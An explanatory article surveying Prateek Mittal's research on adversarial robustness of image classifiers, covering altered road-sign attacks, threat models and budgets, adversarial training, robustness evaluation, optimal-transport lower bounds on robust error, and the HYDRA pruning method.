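# Prateek Mittal's research on adversarial robustness in image classifiers

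## What does it mean for an image classifier to withstand attack?

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes in the pixel values of a picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "stop sign". Adversarial robustness is how well the classifier keeps returning the right label when someone deliberately alters the picture to cause a mistake. Prateek Mittal, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Princeton University, has worked on the subject with students and colleagues since the late 2010s.

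Mittal came to adversarial robustness from computer security. According to Princeton Engineering's *Jamieson, Mittal named IEEE Fellows* (2026), Mittal moved to Princeton in 2013 and did earlier work on how attackers can compromise Tor, a tool for anonymous web browsing. *Prateek Mittal*, a profile from the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, lists adversarial machine learning as one of three current interests, along with privacy tools and network security. Nearly all of the research is joint, and the most important co-authors here are Arjun Bhagoji, Daniel Cullina, Vikash Sehwag and Sihui Dai. The work continues, and Princeton University's list of Mittal's publications includes a 2025 paper with Dai, Sehwag, Bhagoji and others on training against attackers who change over time.

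### An altered road sign

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a classifier mislabels it. In *DARTS* (2018), Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, including Mittal, computed a pattern of small colour changes that made a network label an image of one speed-limit sign as a different speed limit. To help the pattern work through a real camera, they optimised it over many copies of the image with random tilts, sizes and brightness levels.

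The researchers then printed the sign as a 30-inch poster, fixed it to a pole and drove towards it from about 25 metres away at 16 km/h, with a camera behind the windscreen. In 92.82% of the frames where the system detected a sign, it returned the label they had chosen. The same network classified 98.5% of ordinary test images correctly. The drive-by result shows that the attack can work on a road, but not how often it would, because the test used only two signs with three runs each, and the researchers thought that pairing one speed limit with another may have helped the attack.

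*Protecting smart machines from smart attacks*, a Princeton Engineering article for general readers, gives Mittal's account of the problem and calls this kind of attack an evasion attack. The adversary manipulates only the inputs to a model that has already trained on genuine data and reached high accuracy. In a poisoning attack, the adversary corrupts the training data instead. Mittal's group made fake restaurant signs with splotches of extra colour, which the network classified as stop signs. Mittal described the changes as "tiny modifications" that were enough to fool the system. He said the field was at "a very basic starting point" for securing machine learning.

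### Threat models and budgets

No classifier can withstand an attacker who may do anything, since such an attacker could replace the picture. Any claim about robustness therefore needs a threat model, which describes what the attacker may do. It includes what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the network completely, including its weights, while a black-box attacker does not. Sitawarin and colleagues designed their signs using one network, then tested them on a second network that they treated as unknown. Their best altered speed-limit sign still worked in 96.68% of frames, so keeping the network secret gave little protection.

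The other part is a way of measuring change and a maximum size for that change, called the budget and written ε. Two measures are the most common. For example, if a greyscale picture has three pixels with brightness values 100, 150 and 200, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and an attacker turns them into 103, 146 and 200, the changes are 3, −4 and 0.

- The ℓ∞ size ("ell-infinity") is the largest single change, ignoring its sign: 4.
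- The ℓ2 size is straight-line distance: √(3² + 4² + 0²) = 5.

Researchers usually divide pixel values by 255, which makes these sizes 4/255 and 5/255. An ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 would allow this alteration, but an ℓ2 budget of the same size would not. An ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every pixel at once as long as none moves far, while an ℓ2 budget limits the combined change, much of which can go into a few pixels. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an ℓ2 change of 1.0 could move one pixel by the full 255, or a thousand pixels by 8 each.

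A sensible budget depends on the images, because the attacker's changes must not alter the true label. Experiments in this field often use a few public data sets: MNIST (small grey images of handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing in the same format), SVHN (digits from photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10 (32-by-32-pixel colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). A common ℓ∞ budget for MNIST is 0.3, which is large but leaves the digits legible. Above 0.5 the test is meaningless, because the attacker could turn every image the same flat grey. For CIFAR-10 the usual budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. These are not equally strict, so a robust accuracy figure means very little without its threat model. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and changing each of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 size of about 1.74,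 more than three times the ℓ2 budget.

These budgets exclude many attacks. In one, Sitawarin and colleagues drew shapes on blank signs, limiting where the colour could change but not by how much. A network that withstands every change of up to 8/255 is not guaranteed to withstand such an attack.

### Robust error as an expected worst case

Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, measured a classifier's performance under attack by an average over worst cases. For a classifier h, with pictures x and true labels y coming from some distribution, the robust error is

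R(h) = E [ max of 1(h(x′) ≠ y) over all x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε ]

Here d is the chosen measure of change, and 1(…) equals 1 when the label is wrong and 0 when it is right. The maximum is inside the average because the attacker sees each picture and its true label before choosing the change. A picture counts as an error if even one change succeeds.

Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 test pictures correctly, but an attacker could make it mislabel 30 of those 90 by altering each one within the budget. Its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered pictures it labels correctly, is 90%. Its robust error is 40%, because it includes both the 30 vulnerable pictures and the 10 that the classifier already mislabeled, which the attacker can leave unchanged.

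### Adversarial training

The obvious remedy is to train on the worst case directly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of E [ max of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all changes δ within the budget ]

The symbol θ stands for the network's weights, and L is the loss, a smooth substitute for counting errors. The loss grows as the network gives the true label less probability. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the trainer solves the outer minimization.

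Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random point within the budget around a training picture. Each round moves every pixel a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, then moves any pixel that has exceeded the budget back to the limit, a step called projection. After a few rounds (seven in the CIFAR-10 experiments), the trainer adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered picture.

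To check whether PGD approximates the true maximum loss well enough, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that there could still be an isolated point with much higher loss that gradient methods rarely reach.

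Their larger CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Under a 20-step PGD attack with ε = 8/255, the adversarially trained version classified 45.8% of images correctly. This was a large advance, although the network still misclassified more than half of the images. Network size also mattered, since small networks trained against a strong attacker sometimes learned nothing useful and gave every image the same label.

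Robust networks are still less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the two kinds, and for 90 robust networks it found a published accuracy for an ordinary network with exactly the same architecture. The robust versions were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images, depending on the data set and threat model.

Adversarial training also works best against attacks that resemble the training data. When Sitawarin and colleagues applied a simpler, single-step form of it to their road-sign network, the success rate of digitally altered traffic signs fell from 54.34% to 2.53%. Altered logos, which resembled nothing in the training set, still succeeded 11.42% of the time.

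### Why measured robustness can be too high

The robust accuracy that researchers report is the share of inputs a classifier still gets right under a particular attack. When the attack fails on an image, either no adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget or the attack missed one. The reported figure is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a weak attack overstates it.

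Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many inflated results to how people ran PGD. A fixed step size often suits the network badly. When a network is extremely confident, numerical rounding can also turn the gradient of the standard loss into zeros, leaving the attack no direction to follow. Dividing the network's outputs by a constant can restore the gradient without changing any label, so the apparent robustness came from the scale of the outputs.

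AutoAttack is a set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, one using the standard loss and the other a loss that ignores the scale of the classifier's outputs. The third searches for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients. A classifier counts as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail.

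Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported for 48 of them, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13. One CIFAR-10 network fell from a reported 31.4% to zero. The PGD version with the standard loss had left that network's accuracy at 89.48%, while the version with the new loss fooled it on every image. The version of the Mądry network they tested dropped only from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

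A certified defence gives a lower bound on a network's true robust accuracy. Certified robust accuracy is the share of inputs for which a proof shows that no attack within the budget succeeds, including attacks nobody has invented. Randomized smoothing, the method of Cohen and colleagues, adds random noise to a picture many times and returns the label that the underlying network gives most often. The larger that label's lead, the larger the ℓ2 distance within which no change can alter the answer. The method estimates the lead by sampling, so the guarantee holds with very high probability. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 67%. A network's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and the lowest accuracy measured under any attack, and the gap between the two can be wide.

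By 2020 there were thousands of papers on adversarial examples but no agreed way to compare defences. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which Sehwag and Mittal co-authored, introduced a public leaderboard for comparing them. The leaderboard fixes the budgets, runs AutoAttack on each entry, and lowers the published accuracy if an outside attack reduces it further. It excludes networks that have zero gradients, contain randomness or solve an optimisation problem for each input, because those features often defeat standard attacks without making the network more robust.

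The leaderboard also flags entries where Square Attack does noticeably better than the gradient attacks, a sign that something is blocking the gradients. One flagged network's accuracy was 18.50% under AutoAttack and fell to 7.40% when the team restarted Square Attack 30 times. So even an AutoAttack score is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Bunzel counted 186 robust networks in RobustBench across four combinations of data set and threat model.

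### Where the Princeton work on limits begins

Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal wanted to step away from the contest between attacks and defences. In their 2018 paper, they studied how many labelled examples robust learning needs to produce a classifier that comes close to the best one in a given family.

Without an attacker, the standard answer uses the VC-dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. A richer family has a higher VC-dimension and needs more examples. To bring in the attacker, Cullina and colleagues replaced each classifier with a "corrupted" one that has an extra output meaning "always wrong". It gives this output wherever the attacker could push the input across the boundary between labels. The same kind of counting then yields an adversarial VC-dimension D, and a sufficient number of examples is

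C · (D log(D/γ) + log(1/δ)) / γ²

where C is a constant, γ is how far above the best possible robust error the learner may end up, and δ is now the permitted chance of failure.

For linear classifiers, which split the space of inputs with a flat boundary, the ordinary VC-dimension is one more than the number of input values. Mittal and his coauthors proved that it stays the same when an attacker can make changes of bounded ℓ2 or ℓ∞ size to the input, so the bound requires no extra data. This does not hold for every family of classifiers. They constructed some with an ordinary VC-dimension of 1 and an adversarial VC-dimension as large as desired, and others where the attacker lowers the VC-dimension. They left neural networks as an open problem.

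The theorem concerns how fast a learner approaches the best classifier in its family, but that classifier may be poor. In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) studied the lowest robust error any classifier can achieve by asking how often an attacker can make examples of two classes indistinguishable.

Two more practical questions followed. Robust networks tend to be large, so the first was whether one can remove most of a network's connections and keep its robustness, which the group attempted with a method called HYDRA. Extra training data helps, so the second was whether robustness learned from synthetic images carries over to real ones, and whether robustness to the attacks used in training carries over to new attacks.

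## How well could the best possible classifier do under attack?

If an attacker can alter a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog until the two are identical, no classifier can label both correctly, because it must give the same answer to the same input. In a 2019 paper, Bhagoji and colleagues used this fact to calculate the lowest error rate under attack that any classifier can reach on two classes of data.

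### Pairing off the examples

The calculation uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. For two classes with the same number of examples, this means assigning a cost to each possible pair of examples, one from each class, and then matching the classes one-to-one so that the average cost is as low as possible. That average is the optimal transport cost. The cost of a pair is often the distance between its members, as in the conditional Wasserstein distance that the group later used to compare real and synthetic images.

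Bhagoji and colleagues instead set the cost to 0 if the attacker can turn both examples into the same input, and to 1 otherwise. Under an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ budget, a pair costs 0 when its members are at most 2ε apart, because the attacker can then move both to the midpoint. They proved that for two equally likely classes

minimum robust error = (1 − C) / 2

where C is the optimal transport cost. If C is 1, the attacker cannot confuse any pair and the minimum error is zero. If C is 0, the attacker can pair off all the data, and no classifier does better than a coin toss.

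For example, suppose class A has examples at 0, 1 and 2 on a number line, class B has examples at 1.5, 5 and 6, and ε is 0.5. Two examples conflict if they are at most 1 apart, so the only conflicts are between the B example at 1.5 and the A examples at 1 and 2. A pairing can use the example at 1.5 only once, so at best one pair costs 0 and the other two cost 1 each. The transport cost is therefore 2/3, and the minimum robust error is 1/6. A classifier can achieve this error by labeling everything below 3 as A and everything else as B, which gets only the example at 1.5 wrong under attack. Without an attacker, a classifier could get all six right.

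For finite data, the theorem is essentially the König–Egerváry theorem, which applies to graphs whose points fall into two groups, with edges only between the groups. In such a graph, the largest set of edges with no shared endpoints is the same size as the smallest set of points that touches every edge. Here each edge is a conflict between two examples, and the smallest set of points contains the examples that the best classifier fails to classify correctly under attack.

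The general proof uses Kantorovich duality, the fact that the minimum transport cost equals the largest value of (average of g over class B) − (average of f over class A). Here f and g can be any functions for which g(b) − f(a) is at most the cost of pairing a with b. Any classifier defines such functions. Let g be 1 on the B examples that the classifier gets right despite the attacker and 0 on the rest, and let f be 0 on the A examples that it gets right despite the attacker and 1 on the rest. Then g(b) − f(a) is 1 only if the classifier gets both a and b right, which requires that they do not conflict. The difference between the averages is 1 − 2 × the robust error, so its value for the best classifier equals the minimum transport cost.

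Some earlier limits on robustness were based on a classifier's mistakes on unaltered data, so they gave no limit for a classifier that made none. The 2019 bound can be positive even when perfect clean accuracy is possible, as on the number line. Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, extended it to a more general description of attacks. In that setting, the transport cost always gives a lower bound on the error. This bound is not always achievable, but it is for attacks limited by a distance under which any two inputs have a midpoint.

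### Conditions for continuous data

Robust error needs a careful definition on continuous data. It depends on the probability that an example falls within ε of a region where the classifier gives the wrong label, so defining it requires enlarging that region by ε in every direction and measuring the result. Pydi and Jog (2022) proved in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* that this can fail, because for any positive ε there is a Borel set (the standard kind of set to which probability theory assigns a probability) whose enlargement is not a Borel set.

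They gave two remedies. The first extends the probabilities to a larger collection of sets, the universal completion, which contains the enlargement of every Borel set. The second applies to Euclidean space, such as the space of pixel values, where the robust error is well defined for any Lebesgue measurable region because only the edge of the enlargement is in doubt, and the edge has zero volume. Finite data sets do not have this problem, so it does not affect the experiments below.

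Pydi and Jog also extended the theorem to classes that are not equally likely, using a form of transport between distributions of unequal total mass. They noted that zero robust error is possible only if the two classes are at least 2ε apart.

### Why robustness can cost clean accuracy

For one kind of continuous data, Bhagoji and colleagues found the best classifier explicitly. Each class follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with the same covariance Σ, and the class means are μ and −μ. The attacker's best strategy is to shift every example of one class by a fixed amount z, and every example of the other class by the same amount in the opposite direction, so that the classes move closer together. This leaves means of μ − z and −(μ − z). The minimum robust error is Q(α*), where

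α* = the smallest value of √((μ − z)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ − z)) over all shifts z within the budget

and Q(α) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds α. A linear classifier achieves this error, so nothing more complicated can do better.

The best boundary can depend on the attacker's budget. Suppose the covariance is the identity matrix, μ has one coordinate of 1 and a hundred coordinates of 0.1, and the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. Without an attacker, the small coordinates together are as useful as the large one. The length of μ is √(1 + 100 × 0.01) = 1.41, so the lowest possible clean error is Q(1.41), or 7.9%. The attacker can subtract 0.1 from every coordinate of the mean, which reduces the small coordinates to 0 and the large one to 0.9. The best classifier under attack therefore ignores the small coordinates.

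| Classifier | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Best without an attacker (uses all 101 coordinates) | 7.9% | 26.2% |
| Best under attack (uses only the large coordinate) | 15.9% | 18.4% |

No classifier achieves both the 7.9% and the 18.4%. Bhagoji and colleagues traced this trade-off to a mismatch between how the attacker measures change and how the data is spread. If the two have the same shape, one classifier is best at every attack budget. The result shows that some loss of clean accuracy can be unavoidable even with perfect training, but it does not explain how much robust image classifiers lose, because photographs are not Gaussian.

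Mittal and his coauthors derived the exact lowest expected error for a learner that has to estimate μ from a given number of examples. This closed a gap of a factor of log d, where d is the number of coordinates, between earlier upper and lower estimates of how many examples a robust classifier needs.

### Comparing the bound with trained networks

To apply the theorem to images, Bhagoji and colleagues took 2,000 training images from each of classes 3 and 7 in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They measured the ℓ2 distance between every pair of images from different classes, marked the pairs within 2ε of each other, and used a standard matching algorithm to find the transport cost. They then compared the bound with the error of adversarially trained networks under PGD on the same data. Without an attacker, these networks could separate the two classes with 99.9% accuracy on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST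 and 97% on CIFAR-10.

The networks' robust error was above the minimum, and the gap widened as the budget grew. The true gap may be larger, since a stronger attack than PGD might have found more errors. Adversarial training no longer converged beyond ε = 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10.

The attacker needs a much larger ℓ2 budget to reduce the best possible classifier to guessing on CIFAR-10 than on the other two data sets, so by this measure the CIFAR-10 classes are the furthest apart. Yet training failed on CIFAR-10 at a smaller budget than on the others. The authors suggested that at such budgets many attacked examples lie close to the boundary between the classes, which makes the problem very hard for a network. Under ℓ∞ budgets, the classes were so well separated that the bound was not very informative.

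### Bounds on confidence

Networks are usually trained to minimise cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the true label. It is 0 for a confident correct answer and 0.693 for an even guess between two classes. The gap found in 2019 could have come from training on this loss instead of the error rate. Bhagoji, Cullina, Sehwag and Mittal tested this idea in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021) by finding the lowest possible cross-entropy under attack.

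They described the problem with a conflict graph. Each example is a point, and an edge joins two examples of different classes if the attacker can turn both into the same input. Let q(v) be the lowest probability of the true label that the attacker can force for example v. If u and v share an edge, the classifier has to divide its probability between two labels at the shared input, so q(u) + q(v) can be at most 1. The bound is the smallest value of

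−Σ p(v) log q(v)

under these constraints, where p(v) is the probability of example v. This is a convex problem, so it has no false minima. The authors wrote an algorithm for it that ran up to 3,000 times faster than a general-purpose solver.

On the number line, the classifier with the lowest error gets the B example at 1.5 wrong. Doing the same under cross-entropy would make the loss infinite, because the true label would have probability zero. The classifier with the lowest cross-entropy instead assigns probability 1/3 to B and 2/3 to A at the disputed inputs.

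The team used 5,000 images per class and tested the networks with AutoAttack. On Fashion-MNIST at ε = 5, the lowest possible cross-entropy was 0.401, and adversarial training reached 0.451. A much deeper network reduced the 0.451 to about 0.42. More than 15 alternative activation functions (the simple nonlinear steps inside a network) made no significant difference.

They also tried training on the optimal probabilities instead of labels that treat the true class as certain. At large budgets the optimal classifier sometimes favours the wrong class, so they set a minimum probability for the true class. Training on these "clipped soft labels" gave a cross-entropy of 0.419, which closed almost two thirds of the gap. The cross-entropy on test images was 0.420.

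Adversarial training can therefore come close to the optimum on an easy pair of classes. On CIFAR-10, the cross-entropy gap was far larger even at moderate budgets. Training networks to minimize cross-entropy instead of error cannot be the only cause of the 2019 gap, because they also fall short of the optimal cross-entropy.

### More than two classes

With three or more classes, a graph of pairs can miss some conflicts. Suppose three equally likely examples come from three different classes, and the attacker can make any two of them identical. If the attacker can also turn all three into the same input, the classifier can do no better than guess among three labels, for an error of 2/3. If the attacker can only merge two at a time, a classifier that guesses between the two possible labels has an error of 1/2.

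Dai, Ding, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification...*, recorded these larger conflicts in a conflict hypergraph, in which one edge can join several examples. Within each edge, the probabilities of the true labels can add up to at most 1. Maximising the average probability under these constraints is a linear program, and its solution gives the minimum robust error. The paper also showed that a classifier that chooses labels at random can do better than one that gives each input a fixed label. In the second case above, a classifier with fixed labels gets only one of the three examples right. With two classes, fixed labels are as good as random ones.

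The team took 1,000 images each of planes, birds and ships from CIFAR-10 and trained a large network with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that did better than the plain version in this test. At a budget where the minimum error was near 0, the network's error stayed around 0.6, compared with 0.67 for always answering "plane". The gap between the network's error and the minimum was much larger than in the two-class experiments. Larger networks helped slightly at small budgets and did not help at larger ones. The team suggested that either the networks cannot represent the best classifier or training fails to find it, but did not determine which.

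The full linear program for all ten classes was too large to solve, so Dai and colleagues computed lower and upper bounds on the minimum error. Leaving out the larger conflicts gives the lower bound, and a result from graph theory gives the upper bound. At the small budgets researchers normally use, the two bounds were nearly equal, so considering only pairs of conflicting examples was enough in practice. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 3, the hypergraph had about 3 million three-way conflicts and 10 million four-way conflicts, and none of them changed the computed bound.

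They also compared the bound with certified defences. The best certified CIFAR-10 network on a public leaderboard had an error of 0.6 at ε = 1 and 0.8 at ε = 2, while the minimum was 0 at both. This comparison is less direct, because a certified error counts every image without a guarantee as a mistake, even if no attack can change how the network classifies it.

In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, García Trillos and García Trillos (2025) credited the 2019 paper with pioneering the use of optimal transport for bounds that hold for every classifier. They derived exact bounds for cross-entropy with any number of classes, and for a family of losses between cross-entropy and the plain error rate. The new bounds are tighter than the minimum error, which researchers could already use as a lower limit on cross-entropy. The test on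 real images used only 50 images each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, but the solver still failed to converge for cross-entropy at large ℓ∞ budgets.

### What a bound of zero means

These gaps show that a nearly perfect robust classifier exists for the training images and that training fails to find it, but they are weak evidence that one exists for new images. When the bound is zero, every pair of training images from different classes is more than 2ε apart. A program that stored all the training images and gave each input the label of the nearest one would then have zero robust error on those images, but it could still do badly on others.

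Bhagoji and colleagues raised this problem in 2021. With 5,000 images per class, their bound was zero up to a budget of about 3 on MNIST and 4 on CIFAR-10, and they warned that the classifier achieving it might not generalise. The bound also rose as they added images, because a larger sample contains more conflicts. A bound computed from a few thousand images is therefore likely to be too low for the full population.

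They measured the effect on artificial Gaussian data, for which they could calculate the population bound exactly. In 100 dimensions the two classes overlapped, but the sampled points were so far apart that the sample contained no conflicts at small budgets. The difference between the sample bound and the population bound grew with the number of dimensions, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions.

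On average, the minimum error for a sample cannot exceed the minimum for the population, because the population's best classifier can also be used on the sample. A clearly positive bound is therefore evidence of a real limit on new images, while a bound of zero leaves open whether such a limit exists. The gap on the training images is still a failure of training, since the networks could not fit even the data they had seen.

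Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, showed why it is difficult to correct the sample bound with a standard margin of error when the budget is a hard limit. Their example has three equally likely classes, each a single point in the plane: (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The budget is 1, and distance is the sum of the horizontal and vertical changes. The attacker can move all three points to (0, 0), so the minimum error is 2/3. If the third point starts any farther left, the attacker can no longer move it to the same place as either of the others, and the minimum error drops to 1/3. Small changes in the data can cause sudden drops like this, but not sudden rises.

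Kim and Kwon got around the problem by replacing the hard limit with a penalty that rises smoothly as the attacker makes larger changes. They then proved central limit theorems, which describe how the minimum loss varies from sample to sample. One theorem describes variation around the average minimum loss for samples of the same size, which may differ from the population value. They had to add random noise to the inputs to centre the other theorem on a population value.

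They also bounded how much worse a classifier that is optimal for a sample of n examples can do on the population. In d ≥ 3 dimensions, the bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), so if d were 3,072, halving it would take 2^3072 times as many images. If the data occupy only a small part of the space, as photographs may, the rate depends on a smaller effective dimension.

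## Can a robust network be made much smaller and stay robust?

The processor in a camera or a phone may have room only for a small classifier. Adversarial training makes it harder to use a small network, because robustness takes more capacity than ordinary accuracy. In *HYDRA*, Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured the difference by training networks from scratch with 75% of their connections missing. These networks reached 92% of the full version's accuracy after ordinary training, but only 74% of its robust accuracy after adversarial training at ε = 8/255.

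The team, which included Sehwag and Mittal at Princeton and Shiqi Wang and Suman Jana at Columbia University, therefore trained a large network and then pruned it by removing connections.

### Removing the smallest weights

Each connection in a network multiplies its input by a number called a weight. The standard pruning method in 2020 was to train a large network, delete the connections with weights closest to zero, and fine-tune the remaining weights by training them a little longer. The pruning ratio is the share of connections deleted.

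Ordinary networks can be made much smaller and stay fairly accurate. Sehwag and colleagues deleted 99% of the connections in VGG-16, an image classifier with 15.3 million weights, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.1% to 86.1%. When they did the same to an adversarially trained VGG-16, its robust accuracy fell from 51.9% to 34.1%.

One weakness of the rule is that it considers only the size of each weight. A connection contributes its weight times its input, and the attacker can change the input. A small weight on a signal that survives the attack may therefore matter more than a large weight on a signal the attacker can reverse. The rule cannot detect this because it never uses the loss on attacked images.

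### How HYDRA chooses what to keep

HYDRA treats the choice of connections as a training problem of its own:

min over m of E [ L(θ ⊙ m, x, y) ], with at most k entries of m equal to 1

θ is the list of trained weights, and m is a mask with a 1 for each weight to keep and a 0 for each weight to delete. ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and L is a robust loss, such as the loss on adversarial examples. There are too many possible masks to try them all, so HYDRA gives each weight an adjustable importance score. Ramanujan and colleagues had used the same idea to find accurate sub-networks inside random, untrained networks.

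1. Train the full network adversarially.
2. Give each weight w a starting score of √(6/n) × w / w_max, where n is the number of inputs to each unit in that layer and w_max is the size of the layer's largest weight.
3. Run the network using only the weights whose scores are largest in size, ignoring sign. Compute the robust loss, then adjust all the scores to reduce it, including the scores of weights that were switched off. The weights themselves stay fixed.
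4. After 20 passes through the training data, keep the top-scoring weights and delete the rest.
5. Fine-tune the remaining weights with adversarial training.

Step 3 needs an approximation because each weight is either on or off, and a tiny change in its score usually has no effect. The method therefore computes gradients as if the on-off switch varied smoothly with the score. A switched-off weight then still gets a gradient, which estimates how the loss would change if the weight were switched back on.

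For example, suppose a unit has four incoming weights, 0.8, −0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and only two can be kept. Without the constant √(6/n), the sizes of their scores start at 1, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125, so the first choice is 0.8 and −0.5, as under the older rule. Now suppose that on an attacked image all four inputs are 1, and that the loss falls by as much as the output rises. The −0.5 weight lowers the output, so its score shrinks while the others grow. With a step size of 0.4, the new sizes are 1.32, 0.425, 0.495 and 0.165. The 0.3 weight replaces the −0.5 weight, and the unit's output rises from 0.3 to 1.1.

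Sehwag and colleagues saw the same pattern in real networks. HYDRA deleted most of the weights that were very close to zero, as the older rule does, but it kept some fairly small weights and deleted larger ones instead.

### Results at a 99% pruning ratio

The main test used VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and a 50-step PGD attack. Pruning 99% of the weights leaves about 153,000.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
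|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 82.7% | 51.9% |
| HYDRA | 73.2% | 41.7% |
| HYDRA with random starting scores | 65.4–66.3% | 36.4–36.8% |
| Smallest weights removed | 63.2% | 34.1% |
| Small network trained from scratch | 34.4% | 24.6% |

HYDRA was clearly better than the older rule, but it still lost ten points of robust accuracy. At a 90% pruning ratio, it lost only 2.4 points, compared with 4.2 for the older rule.

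Much of the gain came from the starting scores. With random starting scores, HYDRA's robust accuracy at 99% pruning was only about 2.5 points above the older rule's, compared with 7.6 points for the full method. At 90% pruning, random starts did worse than the older rule. The search therefore works best when it starts from the older rule's choice of weights and swaps some of them. Removing the constant from the formula lowered robust accuracy just after pruning from 35.8% to 31.6%.

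Other researchers had already tried to improve robust pruning with ADMM, an optimisation method that moves the network towards a sparse solution in stages but still selects weights by size. Sehwag and colleagues started from the same trained VGG-16 as the ADMM work and used the same adversarial training. With 99% of the weights removed, HYDRA reached a robust accuracy of 37.9%, compared with 34.1% for ADMM. At 90%, the difference was only 0.7 percentage points. On MobileNet-v2, which is already compact, the network pruned by 99% with ADMM did no better than guessing, while HYDRA reached 26.4%.

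Pruning did not seem to hide weaknesses from the PGD attack. Switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowered the measured robust accuracy of the unpruned VGG-16 by 3.6 points, to 48.3%, and that of a 95% pruned version by 3.7 points, to 44.8%.

ImageNet was much harder. When HYDRA pruned 99% of the connections in ResNet-50, a larger network, robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255 fell from 32.0% to 13.0%. HYDRA made better use of the remaining connections than the older rule, which left 9.8%, but 1% of the original connections was far too few for a thousand classes.

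### The largest gains

HYDRA also works with training methods that aim for certified robust accuracy, since the same search can minimise their losses. The paper's largest gain, 34.1 percentage points, came with one of these methods, MixTrain, on SVHN at a 95% pruning ratio. HYDRA reached a certified robust accuracy of 53.7%, compared with 19.6% for the older rule.

However, the older rule's network had collapsed. Its clean accuracy was also 19.6%, which is what a network would get by labeling every image a 1, the most common digit in the test set. The gain shows that HYDRA can keep a network trainable where the older rule fails, but it is a poor measure of the usual difference between the two. The average gain across all twelve MixTrain comparisons was 8.8 points, or about 6.1 without the five in which the older rule's network collapsed. HYDRA's network also collapsed in two of those five.

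The NeurIPS meta-reviewer for *HYDRA* (2020) called the idea simple and the experiments thorough, but asked for the strongest possible baseline throughout. Most of the published comparisons are still with smallest-weight pruning.

### Robust networks inside ordinary ones

Sehwag and colleagues also used the search on a VGG-16 trained without adversarial examples, which had 95.0% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. They searched for the half of its connections that gave the lowest adversarial loss, then deleted the other half without fine-tuning what remained. The resulting sub-network had 43.5% robust accuracy, not far below the 51.9% of a network trained adversarially from the start.

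Every remaining weight kept the value that ordinary training had given it, so deleting connections was enough to create most of the robustness. The search for which connections to delete was itself a form of adversarial training, so ordinary training alone did not produce the robust network. The search used labelled images and attacks to decide whether to keep or delete each of millions of connections, instead of adjusting their weights.

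The same search can change the kind of robustness a network has. The team extracted a half-size sub-network from an adversarially trained VGG-16, and it reached a certified robust accuracy of 63.6% under randomized smoothing. This was higher than the accuracy of a full network trained for smoothing (61.1%) or of that network's best half-size sub-network (60.7%).

### Smaller files, but not always faster networks

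A network with 99% of its weights deleted needs much less storage, but it does not automatically run faster, because the deleted weights are scattered through each layer and ordinary processors multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, including the zeros. *Adversarial Pruning* (2024), a survey and benchmark of these methods, notes that removing individual weights gives a limited speedup.

Removing whole filters, the groups of weights that each scan an image for one pattern, does make the blocks smaller, but it also reduces accuracy much more. When Sehwag and colleagues removed half the filters from VGG-16, robust accuracy fell from about 51% to 38.0% with HYDRA and 34.7% with the older rule. Clean accuracy was only 52.9% even with HYDRA. With 90% of the filters removed, robust accuracy was below 17% with both methods.

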